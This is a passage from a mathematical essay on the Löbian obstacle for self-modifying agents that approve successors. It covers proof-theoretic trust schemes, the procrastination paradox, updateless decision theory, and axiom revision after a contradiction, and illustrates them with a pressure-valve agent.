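PA can carry out this argument, so PA + Y proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA + Y is inconsistent, so PA refutes Y. But every Tₙ proves Y, so every Tₙ is inconsistent.

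Step 2 works only because PA can prove that *every* theory in the series proves the next one consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair removes this. Let ψ(n) be the statement "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". Tₙ now consists of PA and, for each φ, the axiom

*if ψ(n), then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).*

Suppose that ZFC is consistent. For any particular n, PA can prove ψ(n) by a finite check, so Tₙ still proves reflection for Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, because that is Con(ZFC), so step 2 fails. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that the series is consistent if ZFC is. An agent that starts with T₀ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on without end. Each agent's theory is at least as strong as PA.

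The drawback is that every Tₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. If we add Con(ZFC) to every theory in the series, the condition ψ(n) holds for all n at once. Each enlarged theory also proves that the next one is consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ refuted Con(ZFC), reflection would make Con(ZFC) false. The three-step argument therefore applies again and shows that the enlarged theories are inconsistent, so each Tₙ refutes Con(ZFC). Like U, the original theories Tₙ are consistent but not Σ1-sound.

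If ZFC is inconsistent, let N be the first number that encodes a contradiction. The extra axioms of T_N then have a false condition, so T_N is just PA. T_{N−1} is PA with reflection for PA, and so on down to T₀. An agent that starts with T₀ can rewrite itself N times before it gets stuck, and its theory stays consistent. This is also the only case in which T₀ is sound, because T₀ proves that ZFC is inconsistent. The condition gives no protection if PA is inconsistent, because every theory in the series contains PA.

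### The button as a test

The procrastination paradox from the previous section is a good test for designs like this one. Suppose agent n uses Tₙ and presses the button unless its suggester supplies a proof in Tₙ that some later agent will press it. The earlier argument for waiting gives such a proof for every n, because reflection for Tₙ₊₁ lets agent n rely on whatever the next agent has proved.

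If the suggesters supply these proofs, every agent waits and nobody presses the button. Each Tₙ has then proved a false statement. The theories may still all be consistent, so a search for contradictions would never expose the problem.

The argument applies to any infinite series of theories in which each proves reflection for the next, because it doesn't depend on ZFC or the condition ψ(n). Yudkowsky, in *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if every theory in such a series extends PA and proves the next one sound, all of them have only nonstandard models. In such a model, an agent does press the button, but its number in the sequence is larger than every standard natural number.

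*A simple model of the Loebstacle* describes a general pattern in which the strongest fixes for the Löbian obstacle lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can lead to endless procrastination. The pattern extends beyond formal proof to agents that rely on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the oracle. The oracle avoids paradox by answering some questions at random. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, these agents are candidates for trusting their successors, but they also fail the button test.

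### Trust in claims that a finite check could refute

A sound series has to give up part of the reflection schema. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found. It keeps the condition ψ(n) but replaces reflection with consistency, so that Tₙ is PA plus the single axiom

*if ψ(n), then Con(Tₙ₊₁).*

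The proof that these theories are consistent starts inside ZFC by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a first number N that encodes a contradiction, T_N is equivalent to PA, T_N₋₁ is equivalent to PA + Con(PA), and so on down to T₀. ZFC proves that all theories of this kind are consistent, including T₀. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".

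Reasoning outside ZFC shows that if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove it, since the inconsistency of T₀ is a Σ1 sentence. ZFC would then prove its own consistency and so be inconsistent. The consistency of each later theory follows from that of the one before, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both Con(Tₙ₊₁) and its negation. Since all the theories are consistent, the axiom that each adds to PA is true, and the theories are sound.

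Tₙ still proves reflection for Tₙ₊₁ when φ is a Π1 sentence. If φ were false, one of its finite checks would fail, and Tₙ₊₁ could prove this by running that check. So if Tₙ₊₁ also proved φ, it would be inconsistent, but Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The valve agent can therefore approve a successor if the goal is that the pressure never exceeds 5 bar, as long as a computation can settle whether the pressure exceeds 5 bar before any given minute. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world". The agent cannot approve a successor in this way if the goal is that the valve opens eventually. This restriction also lets the design pass the button test. "Some later agent will press the button" is a Σ1 sentence, so an agent cannot rely on its successor's proof of it. And since the theories are sound, no agent can prove that the button will be pressed when it won't be.

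Each theory is weaker than the one before it, since Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and also Con(Tₙ₊₁), which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. But the loss is eventually slight. Logicians often measure a theory's strength by an ordinal, and since ordinals cannot decrease forever, all the theories from some point on have the same ordinal.

Fallenstein shows that an agent that doubts ZFC can instead use a ψ(n) which states that n does not encode a contradiction in T₀, the first theory of the series. Each agent's trust in the next then depends on a check for a contradiction in T₀. This series is consistent as long as PA, PA + Con(PA) and all further theories in that sequence are consistent, which is a much weaker assumption than the consistency of ZFC.

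Both versions assume that the base theory is sound. Suppose the designers unknowingly start from U, which proves its own inconsistency, instead of PA. Each theory in the series then proves that the next one is consistent. This implies Con(U), which U refutes, so the whole series is inconsistent even though U is consistent.

### Comparing utilities with the repaired axiom

Fallenstein and Soares use this series to repair the trust axiom that made their first agents inconsistent. The old axiom covered every property φ(k). In the repaired version, an agent with Tₙ can prove "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(k), then φ(k)" only when φ(k) has the form "for every ℓ, ψ(k, ℓ)", where a program can determine whether ψ(k, ℓ) holds. (This ψ can be any such property, not just the earlier condition about ZFC.)

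Their agents act on proofs that an action has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. Utility adds up over an endless future, so no finite check can establish such a comparison. To bring it into the required form, Fallenstein and Soares assume that the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1 and multiply it by a discount factor that shrinks fast enough for the total to be finite. The claim that action a is at least as good as the fallback is then equivalent to this:

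*For all m and m′: the discounted utility of a up to step m, plus the most it could gain afterwards, is at least the discounted utility of the fallback up to step m′.*

If a is worse, a finite calculation will show it. Suppose the discount factors are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. The fallback has utility 1 at step 0 and 0 at every later step, for a total of 1. Action a has utility 0 at steps 0 and 1 and utility 1 at every later step, for a total of 1/2. After step 1, a has gained nothing and can gain at most 1/2, while the fallback already has 1. The check therefore fails with m = 1 and m′ = 0, and no later steps need to be calculated.

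With this restatement, an agent that uses Tₙ can prove that if a later version proves such a comparison in Tₙ₊₁, the comparison is true. Fallenstein and Soares state that the agent can then approve successors much as in their original argument, though they do not spell out the proof. The approach requires the agent to compute the utilities, the discount factors and their infinite sum exactly, as rational numbers. It also does not cover the original button problem, because an agent that does not care when the button gets pressed does not discount.

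### Trust for an unspecified number of steps

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets parent and successor use the same theory. They add a new symbol κ to the language, which stands for some whole number, but no axiom states which. The theory T_κ consists of PA and this trust axiom for every φ:

*if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).*

An agent that learns of a proof may therefore rely on the result only if κ is not 0, and only with κ reduced by one.

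T_κ is consistent because its axioms are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so the trust axioms hold automatically. Now suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem φ(κ) is also true when κ is n. That is what the trust axioms require when κ is n + 1, since φ(κ − 1) is then φ(n). By induction, the axioms are true for every value of κ.

For the statement 0 = 1, the trust axiom amounts to "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent". This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem because T_κ cannot prove that κ > 0.

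To use T_κ, the valve agent needs a criterion that mentions κ. Say that it performs an action only if it can prove that the tank will then stay safe for κ steps. Its successor has the same theory and the same criterion, and building the successor takes one step. The parent can reason as follows:

1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, the successor acts only on a proof in T_κ that its action keeps the tank safe for κ steps. By the trust axiom, the action keeps it safe for κ − 1 steps.
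3. The tank is safe during the step in which the parent builds the successor. (The parent proves this separately.)
4. So if the parent builds the successor, the tank stays safe for κ steps.

The successor can repeat the argument for its own successor, and so on forever. We can also conclude, though the agent cannot, that line 4 is true for every value of κ and so the tank stays safe indefinitely.

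The design passes the button test but is rather strict. Suppose the agent must prove that the button gets pressed within κ + 1 steps. The statement must be true when κ is 0, so the agent can prove it if it presses the button now, but not if it waits. For the same reason, it cannot delegate the pressing to a successor, even a perfectly reliable one.

A bad base theory causes a different failure here. If the designers build T_κ on U instead of PA, T_κ proves its own inconsistency, because U proves that U is inconsistent. The trust axiom for 0 = 1 then implies that κ is 0. T_κ remains consistent, but the agent can justify any action, because every action keeps the tank safe for zero steps. An inconsistent base theory also lets the agent justify any action, because it proves every statement.

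### Acting on what is assertible

Another way to avoid the obstacle is to change the rule for when an agent may act. The constructions so far kept that rule and weakened the trust axiom. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* begins with an agent whose assistant uses the same theory and reports that it has proved Safe(open). The agent knows □Safe(open) but isn't allowed to act on it until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

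Weaver shows that the shortcut mentioned earlier, accepting a proof of □Safe(open) in place of a proof of Safe(open), covers too few cases. The agent may be able to prove "Safe(open) or □Safe(open)" but neither half. Or it may need to know that the pressure stays low in every minute, but be able to prove only that, for each minute, T has a proof that the pressure stays low then. An agent that trusts T should act in both cases, but the shortcut doesn't let it.

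Weaver therefore adds a predicate for "φ is assertible", meaning that there is a perfect rational justification for φ. He writes it as a box, but here we write it as ■φ to keep it apart from provability. Some of its axioms state that ■ works as expected with "and", "or" and "if ..., then". Two others matter most:

- Capture: if φ, then ■φ.
- If ■φ(n) for each number n, then ■(for all n, φ(n)), and conversely.

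Weaver omits the axiom "if ■φ, then φ" because he considers it circular: it would affirm the validity of all justifications, including those that use the axiom itself. He also gives up the law of excluded middle ("φ or not-φ") for sentences that contain ■.

These omissions prevent a contradiction. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "not ■L". If L were true, then by capture ■L would be true, which contradicts L. So L is false. To get a contradiction, we would also have to prove "not ■L", which would require "if ■L, then L". With excluded middle we could derive ■(0 = 1), which is almost as bad.

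Weaver starts with a theory S that extends PA. He forms S■ by adding the axioms for ■ and a further axiom that all of these axioms are assertible. S■ proves the single statement "every theorem of S■ is assertible". The proof goes through a derivation line by line, using the facts that the axioms are assertible and that modus ponens preserves assertibility.

S■ also proves that its own consistency is assertible. As in the earlier crude selector proof, S■ proves that, for each n, it has a proof that n does not encode a contradiction in S■. Each of these claims is therefore assertible, and by the second axiom so is the claim for all n. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply because S■ cannot infer Con(S■) from "Con(S■) is assertible". For the same reason as before, this is no evidence that S■ is consistent.

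Weaver proposes the box rule, under which ■φ permits any action that φ permits. The assistant's report is now enough to permit the action, since every theorem of S■ is assertible. The rule also handles the two harder cases, because ■ distributes over "or" and "for all". Weaver proves that the rule is safe if S is sound, in the sense that for any false sentence φ of arithmetic, S■ proves none of φ, ■φ, ■■φ, and so on.

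S must be more than consistent. If S is U, then S■ is consistent but proves ■(0 = 1), because U proves that 0 = 1 has a proof and every theorem of S■ is assertible. Under the box rule, the agent could then do anything. An inconsistent S has the same effect.

### Delegating actions as well as proofs

The box rule lets an agent act on a particular proof from an assistant. The rule is not enough for a successor that acts on its own, because the parent has to approve all the successor's future judgements at once. If the successor proves ■Safe(open) and opens the valve, the parent can conclude only that Safe(open) is assertible, or that its assertibility is assertible. Each further successor adds another ■ that the parent cannot remove.

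Weaver's simplest proposal lets the second agent think but not act, so it remains an assistant. For a self-modifying agent, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

Weaver also offers a construction for successors that do act. Agent i must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κᵢ times over, which is written as κᵢ boxes in front of the goal. Each agent needs one more box than its successor, so the construction uses the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. No natural numbers satisfy all these axioms, because they would have to decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, because each proof uses only finitely many of them, and any finite set of them can be satisfied. He admits that the solution has a nonstandard flavour and suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large unspecified number.

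This construction seems to permit too much. Weaver assumes that the enlarged system also proves that all its theorems are assertible. For every number n, "κ₁ is greater than n" is a theorem, and the system can prove this. Each of these statements is therefore assertible, and by the axiom for "for all", so is "κ₁ is greater than every number". Since κ₁ is itself a number, 0 = 1 is then assertible. It follows that any goal is assertible κ₁ times over, and every agent in the chain may do anything. The axiom for "for all", which made S■ useful for general claims, therefore appears to rule out using S■ in this way.

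### Giving up assumptions about belief

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* treats the obstacle as a problem for logics of knowledge and belief. If □φ means "the agent believes φ", the derivability conditions become assumptions that the agent believes whatever its logic proves, believes what follows from its beliefs by modus ponens, and believes that it believes each thing it believes (positive introspection). If the agent's language also contains self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs.

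To avoid this, a logic of belief has to give up self-reference or at least one of these assumptions, and each choice has a drawback.

An agent without positive introspection can consistently believe that its beliefs contain no contradiction, as in the earlier example of Feferman's rule. But such an agent may believe that the tank is safe without believing that it believes this, so it predicts its own copies' behavior poorly. It also cannot consistently include the full schema "if I believe φ, then φ" in its logic, because the five-line contradiction in the previous section did not depend on positive introspection.

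An agent that does not use modus ponens resembles the one that used Rosser's rule, which accepted two premises but not the conclusion that followed from them. Another option is to restrict the first assumption, so that "if the agent believes φ, then φ" is true of the agent, but the agent does not have to believe it. Designers can describe a reliable agent this way, but the agent cannot use the description to approve a successor.

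Giving up self-reference isn't a realistic option for an agent that reasons about programs, because arithmetic is enough to construct self-referring sentences. It may look like the easiest option because many simple logics of belief cannot express such sentences anyway.

### Whether proof is the right standard of trust

One might object that all these proposals wrongly base trust on proof. The designers of the valve agent trust T because they understand its axioms, have tested its predictions and know that others have checked the program. A proof in T of T's own reliability would add little, since an inconsistent T would also prove it. On this view, an agent should judge its successor by the same sort of evidence, and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it from doing so.

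The agent needs such proofs to get from the successor's conclusions to its own decision to build the successor, even though the objection is right about their value as evidence for T. If the agent acts only on proofs, evidence that T is reliable can't affect its decisions until someone adds T's reliability as an axiom or changes the rule for acting. Adding the axiom leads back to the inconsistent T*, and Weaver's systems show how easily a new rule can permit too much.

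An agent that relies on evidence instead of proof still has to pass the button test. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the informal argument for waiting does not depend on how the agent works and requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning. A long record of reliable successors might provide that trust. The objection is therefore a good reason to look beyond formal proof, but it doesn't show that doing so removes the difficulty.

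### Agents that maximise expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement of proof. The paper says that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. A property tiles if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones to keep it. The paper builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It describes its results as mathematical sketches.

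Many agents do not trust themselves even in this sense. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. But an agent that sees heads and updates on it expects paying only to lose it $10, so it refuses. Its earlier self would therefore want to modify it to pay.

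Wei Dai's updateless decision theory avoids this conflict. The agent evaluates its options using the probabilities it had before making any observations, and therefore pays. In the version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, which assigns an action to every possible observation.

Demski and colleagues treat self-modification as an action that fixes some of the agent's other responses in advance. Every policy with such actions has an effective policy without them, which gives the fixed responses directly and has the agent only pretend to modify itself where the original policy modifies it. Their first theorem assumes policy fairness, which means that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. The environment may reward or punish what an agent does, but not how it comes to do it. Under this assumption, no self-modifying policy is better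 than its effective policy, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

They find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything in advance, so the agent never faces the hard part of the original problem, which was trusting a decision it can't predict.

UDT 1.0 is closer to that problem, since it chooses each action separately and is uncertain about its other choices. But it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability q, the expected value of pressing red is 5q dollars and that of pressing green is 10(1 − q) dollars. It therefore presses red whenever q is above 2/3. Pressing green both times would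 earn more, so the agent has a reason to modify itself.

The second theorem rules out these cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when judged separately. Under this condition and policy fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues criticise their own theorem because the agent trusts itself only on the "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good, not because of how it makes them. They then try narrower assumptions, such as that each self-modification changes only one response and cannot force another self-modification.

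The kind of inconsistency described in the earlier sections cannot arise here, because the agent does not rely on a theory to justify its actions. Its probabilities can still be badly wrong, and neither theorem requires them to be accurate. If the valve agent were almost certain that its rusted valve closes within one second, it could meet all the conditions of the first theorem and see no reason to change itself.

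## Revising the axioms once a contradiction has appeared

Suppose the valve agent's detector stops and prints a proof of 0 = 1. The proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms, and at least one of them has to go. But the proof does not identify which one. Take the five tank axioms from the earlier discussion of Rosser's rule, where S is short for Safe(open):

1. L (the pressure is low)
2. L → S
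3. B (the outlet is blocked)
4. B → ¬S
5. K (the tank is made of steel)

The contradiction uses axioms 1 to 4, and removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. The agent can still prove S if it removes axiom 3 or 4, and ¬S if it removes axiom 1 or 2. Logic alone does not determine which of the four axioms to remove.

The agent also has to review what it has already done. If it opened the valve because it had proved S using L, and it now gives up L, that proof no longer supports the action. S may still be true, and may have another proof. If the agent has a record of the axioms used in each proof, it can find the affected theorems and withdraw them where necessary, but it cannot undo having opened the valve.

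The best-known theory of belief revision, by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, describes how an agent handles a new statement that contradicts its old beliefs. The agent finds the largest sets of old beliefs consistent with the new statement and chooses among them using epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up. Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *Comparing Dialectical Systems*, object that the theory requires the agent to determine in a single step whether a set of statements is consistent, which no program can do in general. In the 1970s, Robert Jeroslow and Roberto Magari described agents that revise their axioms without this ability.

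### Theories that change over time

Jeroslow's experimental logics, unlike ordinary theories, can withdraw theorems. *Experimental logics and Π⁰₃ theories* (Hájek, 1977) uses a version in which an experimental logic is a program that determines, for any time t and statement φ, whether the agent accepts φ at time t. The agent may revise what it accepts for any reason that a program can compute.

- φ is recurring if the agent accepts it at infinitely many times.
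- φ is stable if the agent accepts it at all times from some point on.
- The logic is convergent if every recurring statement is stable.

The theorems of a convergent logic are its stable statements. They give one meaning to "provable in the long run", which Kaså (2017) uses in *Truth and Proof in the Long Run* for theories whose axioms change.

These theorems form a set that is computable in the limit, which means that a program can keep guessing whether a given statement belongs to the set, and its guesses for each statement eventually stop changing and are correct. Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, gives consistency as an example. A program that answers "consistent" until the detector finds a contradiction, and "inconsistent" from then on, changes its answer at most once and ends up correct about every theory.

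For a convergent logic, the program guesses that φ is a theorem whenever the agent accepts φ. If φ is a theorem, it is stable, so the guesses settle on yes. If φ is not a theorem, it is not recurring, so the agent accepts it only finitely often and the guesses settle on no. Conversely, any set that is computable in the limit gives a convergent logic in which the agent accepts φ whenever the program's current guess is yes.

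Logicians call these the Δ⁰₂ sets. A set is Δ⁰₂ if "x is in the set" and "x is not in the set" can both be written in the form "some number passes every check in an infinite series of finite checks". In a convergent logic, that number is the time after which the agent always accepts x, or never does. Joseph Shoenfield's limit lemma shows that every Δ⁰₂ set is computable in the limit. At time t, the program finds the smallest number that has passed the first t checks for either claim, and guesses that the claim whose checks it passed is true. Numbers that fail a check eventually drop out, so the guesses settle on the right claim.

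Changing the axioms over time does not avoid incompleteness. Jeroslow proved that if a convergent experimental logic is consistent, includes the theorems of PA and is closed under classical rules of proof, then some true Π1 sentence is not one of its theorems. A slightly rearranged version of Godziszewski's proof starts by supposing that all true Π1 sentences are theorems.

1. Then every true sentence of the form "there is a time after which this check always succeeds" is a theorem too. For a suitable time t, "this check succeeds at every time after t" is a true Π1 sentence, and the longer sentence follows from it.
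2. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "there is a time after which the agent never accepts G".
3. If G were not a theorem, the agent would eventually stop accepting it for good. G would then be true and, by line 1, a theorem.
4. So G is a theorem, and there is a time after which the agent always accepts it. By line 1, this fact is also a theorem. But it refutes G, so the logic is inconsistent.

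Some true claim of the form "this program never halts" may therefore never become a permanent theorem of the valve agent, however long it revises its axioms. *Incompleteness for Stably Consistent Formal Systems* (Savelyev, 2020) extends both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to systems with stable consistency, a property meant to reflect how humans are consistent.

### Running a dialectical system by hand

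Magari's dialectical systems revise their axioms only in response to contradictions, and by a fixed rule. Magari wanted to model a mathematician, or a whole community of them, working by trial and error. As Amidei, Andrews and colleagues (2018), in *Trial and Error Mathematics*, describe them, these systems have three ingredients:

- The proposing function puts all statements in a fixed order in which the agent will consider them.
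- The deduction operator derives consequences from any set of statements. At each stage it has found only some of them, and it finds more as time passes.
- The symbol c stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1.

The agent keeps a list of the statements it currently accepts. At each stage in Andrews and San Mauro's formulation, the agent adds the next statement in the order if it has not derived a contradiction from its list. If it has, it finds the shortest initial stretch of the list from which it has derived a contradiction. It replaces the last statement in that stretch with a star, which marks the statement as discarded, and cuts off everything after it. The agent then proposes the statements after the star again, one at a time.

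In one run on the five tank axioms, we suppose the agent adds K before finding the contradiction, because deriving it takes time. We also suppose a sensor later reports that the pressure is not low, and the agent treats this report as given. Andrews and San Mauro show that a dialectical system can take in such reports by adding them to the premises of its deduction operator.

| Stage | List | What happens |
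|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | adds axiom 1 |
| 2 | L, L → S | adds axiom 2 |
| 3 | L, L → S, B | adds axiom 3 |
| 4 | L, L → S, B, B → ¬S | adds axiom 4 |
| 5 | L, L → S, B, B → ¬S, K | adds axiom 5 |
| 6 | L, L → S, B, * | finds the contradiction, discards axiom 4 and cuts off K |
| 7 | L, L → S, B, *, K | proposes K again |
| 8 | * | receives ¬L, discards axiom 1 and cuts off the rest |
| 9 | *, L → S | proposes axiom 2 again |
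| 10 | *, L → S, B | proposes axiom 3 again |
| 11 | *, L → S, B, B → ¬S | proposes axiom 4 again |
| 12 | *, L → S, B, B → ¬S, K | proposes K again |

The agent keeps K, whereas Feferman's rule would have dropped it together with axiom 4. Axiom 4 is also restored at stage 11, because the only contradiction against it depended on L. But if the sensor is right, the agent blamed the wrong axiom at stage 6. Until stage 8 the agent could prove that opening the valve is safe, and from stage 11 it can prove that opening it is not safe.

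### Which axiom gets the blame

The agent discarded B → ¬S because it came last among the axioms in the contradiction. Amidei and colleagues note that dialectical systems have no explicit measure of how valuable an axiom is, although the order in which axioms are proposed partly serves as one. They contrast this with Gärdenfors and Makinson's account, which ties entrenchment to explanatory power. A general law is usually more entrenched than an accidental fact, because a theory explains much less without the law.

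The designers could imitate this by putting L → S and B → ¬S before L and B. The agent would then have discarded B at first, even though the outlet is blocked, but it would have kept both laws. Amidei and colleagues suggest instead giving each axiom a weight and keeping the consistent set with the greatest total weight, so that the order would no longer decide everything. But 30 axioms have over a billion subsets, and the agent can only provisionally treat a subset as consistent.

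For a given order, the procedure converges if the background theory is consistent. The agent can discard the first axiom at most once, because a contradiction that follows from a set of statements will always follow from it. It can discard the second at most twice, once while it accepts the first axiom and once after discarding it. In general, it can discard the n-th axiom at most 2^(n−1) times, so it changes its mind about the fifth axiom of the tank at most a few dozen times, including the times it restores the axiom. In the end, the agent accepts exactly those statements that are consistent with all the earlier statements it has finally accepted. An agent that could recognise consistency immediately would choose the same set in a single pass through the order.

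### Replacing an axiom instead of discarding it

Discarding an axiom can waste information. If an agent accepts "all prime numbers are odd" and then comes across 2, it would do better to switch to "all prime numbers greater than 2 are odd". Andrews and San Mauro use this example to introduce systems with a replacement function, which assigns each statement a substitute to try. A p-dialectical system always replaces a problematic statement, while a q-dialectical system discards it when it finds a contradiction and replaces it when it finds a counterexample.

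Suppose the valve agent has a record of a day when the outlet was blocked, the pressure was low and opening the valve did no harm. It could treat this as a counterexample to its law about blocked outlets and replace B → ¬S with "if B and not L, then ¬S". The new law does not conflict with the other four axioms. The agent can still infer ¬S when the outlet is blocked and the pressure is high, which it could not do if it had discarded the law.

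Replacing axioms introduces a new way to fail, in which the replacements never end. Suppose the valve is stuck, and the axiom "the valve closes within one second" has the replacements "within two seconds", "within three seconds" and so on. Each time the agent waits, it finds another counterexample and replaces the axiom again. Every replacement also discards everything after this axiom in the agent's list, so the agent never settles on any of it. Andrews and San Mauro call a system loopless if this never happens, and point out that no program can determine in general whether a system is loopless. *Trial and Error Mathematics I* (2016) reports that an ordinary program can always list the final conclusions of a system with a loop, so an ordinary theory could have given such an agent the same conclusions.

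### What "more powerful" measures

Researchers already knew that p-dialectical systems are strictly more powerful than Magari's original ones. Andrews and San Mauro proved that q-dialectical systems, which respond to both contradictions and counterexamples, are strictly more powerful than p-dialectical systems, which respond only to counterexamples.

"Powerful" here refers to the sets of statements that systems of a given kind can end up accepting, not to how fast they find contradictions or how many of their final beliefs are true. The more powerful kinds do not solve harder problems, because each kind can produce sets of exactly the same degrees of difficulty (Turing degrees), namely those of the sets that a program can list.

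The proof builds a q-system whose final set differs from that of every p-system. In rough outline, the construction against one p-system has both systems start with the statements a, b and c in that order.

1. The q-system gets rid of a. It can discard a, which leaves b before c, or replace a with c, which puts c before b. The p-system must also get rid of a, or the final sets will differ. But it can only replace a with whatever its replacement function prescribes. The q-system therefore chooses the option that leaves b and c in the opposite order from the p-system's list.
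2. Suppose the q-system now has c first and the p-system has b first. The designers make b and c contradict each other, so the q-system discards b. To match it, the p-system must find a counterexample to b that does not depend on c, because c comes later in its list.
3. The designers then make c contradictory by itself. The q-system discards c and takes b back. The p-system cannot take b back without giving up some other statement that the q-system keeps.

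The full proof uses this strategy against all p-systems at once, giving some priority over others so that the strategies do not interfere with each other forever.

The result does not carry over to an agent like ours, which reasons in classical logic. Amidei and colleagues studied systems whose deduction operators obey the classical rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". Under these rules, a q-system has no advantage over Magari's original kind. It eventually accepts the negation of the statement that signals a counterexample. From then on every counterexample is also a contradiction, so the system stops replacing axioms. A p-system, which in their version replaces an axiom whenever it finds a contradiction, can reach final sets that neither of the other kinds can. For the valve agent, the useful change is therefore to replace an axiom when it finds a contradiction.

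### Consistent in the end, but not necessarily right

The agent cannot tell from the limit on discards when it has discarded an axiom for the last time. Suppose its first axiom is "P never halts", which it will discard if it finds that P halts. To know that it will never discard this axiom, the agent would have to know that P never halts. Andrews and San Mauro make the general point that no finite stage can certify that the current list is consistent. Like an agent that uses Feferman's rule, this agent must therefore either wait forever or act on an axiom that it may later discard.

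Convergence also doesn't guarantee truth. Without the sensor's report, our agent would have kept L forever and never taken back B → ¬S. The same kind of error can occur in arithmetic, where no sensor can correct it. Suppose the agent treats PA as given and proposes not-Con(PA) before Con(PA). If PA is consistent, then not-Con(PA) is false, but PA + not-Con(PA) is still consistent, so the agent never has a reason to discard not-Con(PA). When it reaches Con(PA), it finds a contradiction and discards Con(PA), even though Con(PA) is true.

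Proposing Con(PA) first would prevent this mistake, but no computable order prevents all mistakes of this kind. Amidei and colleagues show that a loopless, consistent system with classical rules eventually accepts either φ or not-φ for every φ. *Godel-Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories* (2015) points out that, by Jeroslow's theorem, no complete extension of PA that is computable in the limit can contain all true Π1 sentences. The agent must therefore reject some true Π1 sentence and accept its negation, which falsely claims that some program halts. Its final theory is consistent but not Σ1-sound, and no later revision will correct the error.

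The agent avoids this if it considers only a limited list of axioms about its tank and leaves other questions open. Its final theory is then true if the surviving axioms are true, but the procedure cannot ensure that they are.

### Going back to an earlier theory

At stage 6 the agent cut its list back to an earlier point and then began to rebuild it. A simpler agent could stop after cutting the list back. It only has to find the most recently adopted axiom in the proof of the contradiction and restore the theory it had before adopting that axiom, without judging which axiom is false.

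Going back to an older theory removes the contradiction the agent found, but the older theory may contain others that the agent has not found yet. It also removes everything the agent has learned since, including harmless axioms such as K. Going further back, to the small theory that the designers checked by hand, makes another contradiction less likely but loses more of what the agent has learned.

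A worse problem arises when the newest axiom is the true one. In the rusted valve example, the agent's observation that the valve is still open contradicts a false axiom about how fast it closes. Rolling back deletes the observation and keeps the false axiom, so the contradiction returns the next time the agent shuts the valve. If the agent keeps restoring and re-adopting the same statements, some of them will be recurring but not stable, so the agent will not converge. The agent could exempt observations from deletion, but it would then have to choose an older axiom to blame, and rollback was supposed to avoid that choice.

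A self-modifying agent has to restore its earlier code along with its earlier axioms, because while its theory was inconsistent it may have relied on a worthless proof to install a new proof checker or build a successor. The restore program must be one that the inconsistent agent could not modify. The agent may have no way to recall a successor that runs on another machine.

### Containing the contradiction

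Paraconsistent logics let an agent keep both φ and not-φ without proving everything else. Many reject the last step in the proof of explosion, which infers ψ from "φ or ψ" and not-φ. In Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, for example, a statement can be true, false or both. If φ is both true and false and ψ is only false, then "φ or ψ" and not-φ both hold but ψ does not.

With this logic, the valve agent can keep all five tank axioms. The contradiction about opening the valve no longer yields proofs that unrelated actions are safe. Unlike in classical logic, the agent can safely keep using the parts of its theory unrelated to the conflict while it looks for the axiom at fault.

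But the same change removes much ordinary reasoning. If L → S means "not L, or S", as it does in classical logic, the agent can no longer use modus ponens to derive S from L and L → S, even if its axioms are consistent. This is because when L is both true and false and S is simply false, L and L → S both hold but S doesn't. Designers can add a different "if ..., then" that allows modus ponens, but they then have to rewrite the axioms and check which older proofs still work. Proof by contradiction also becomes unreliable, because the contradiction may come from the axioms rather than the assumption being tested.

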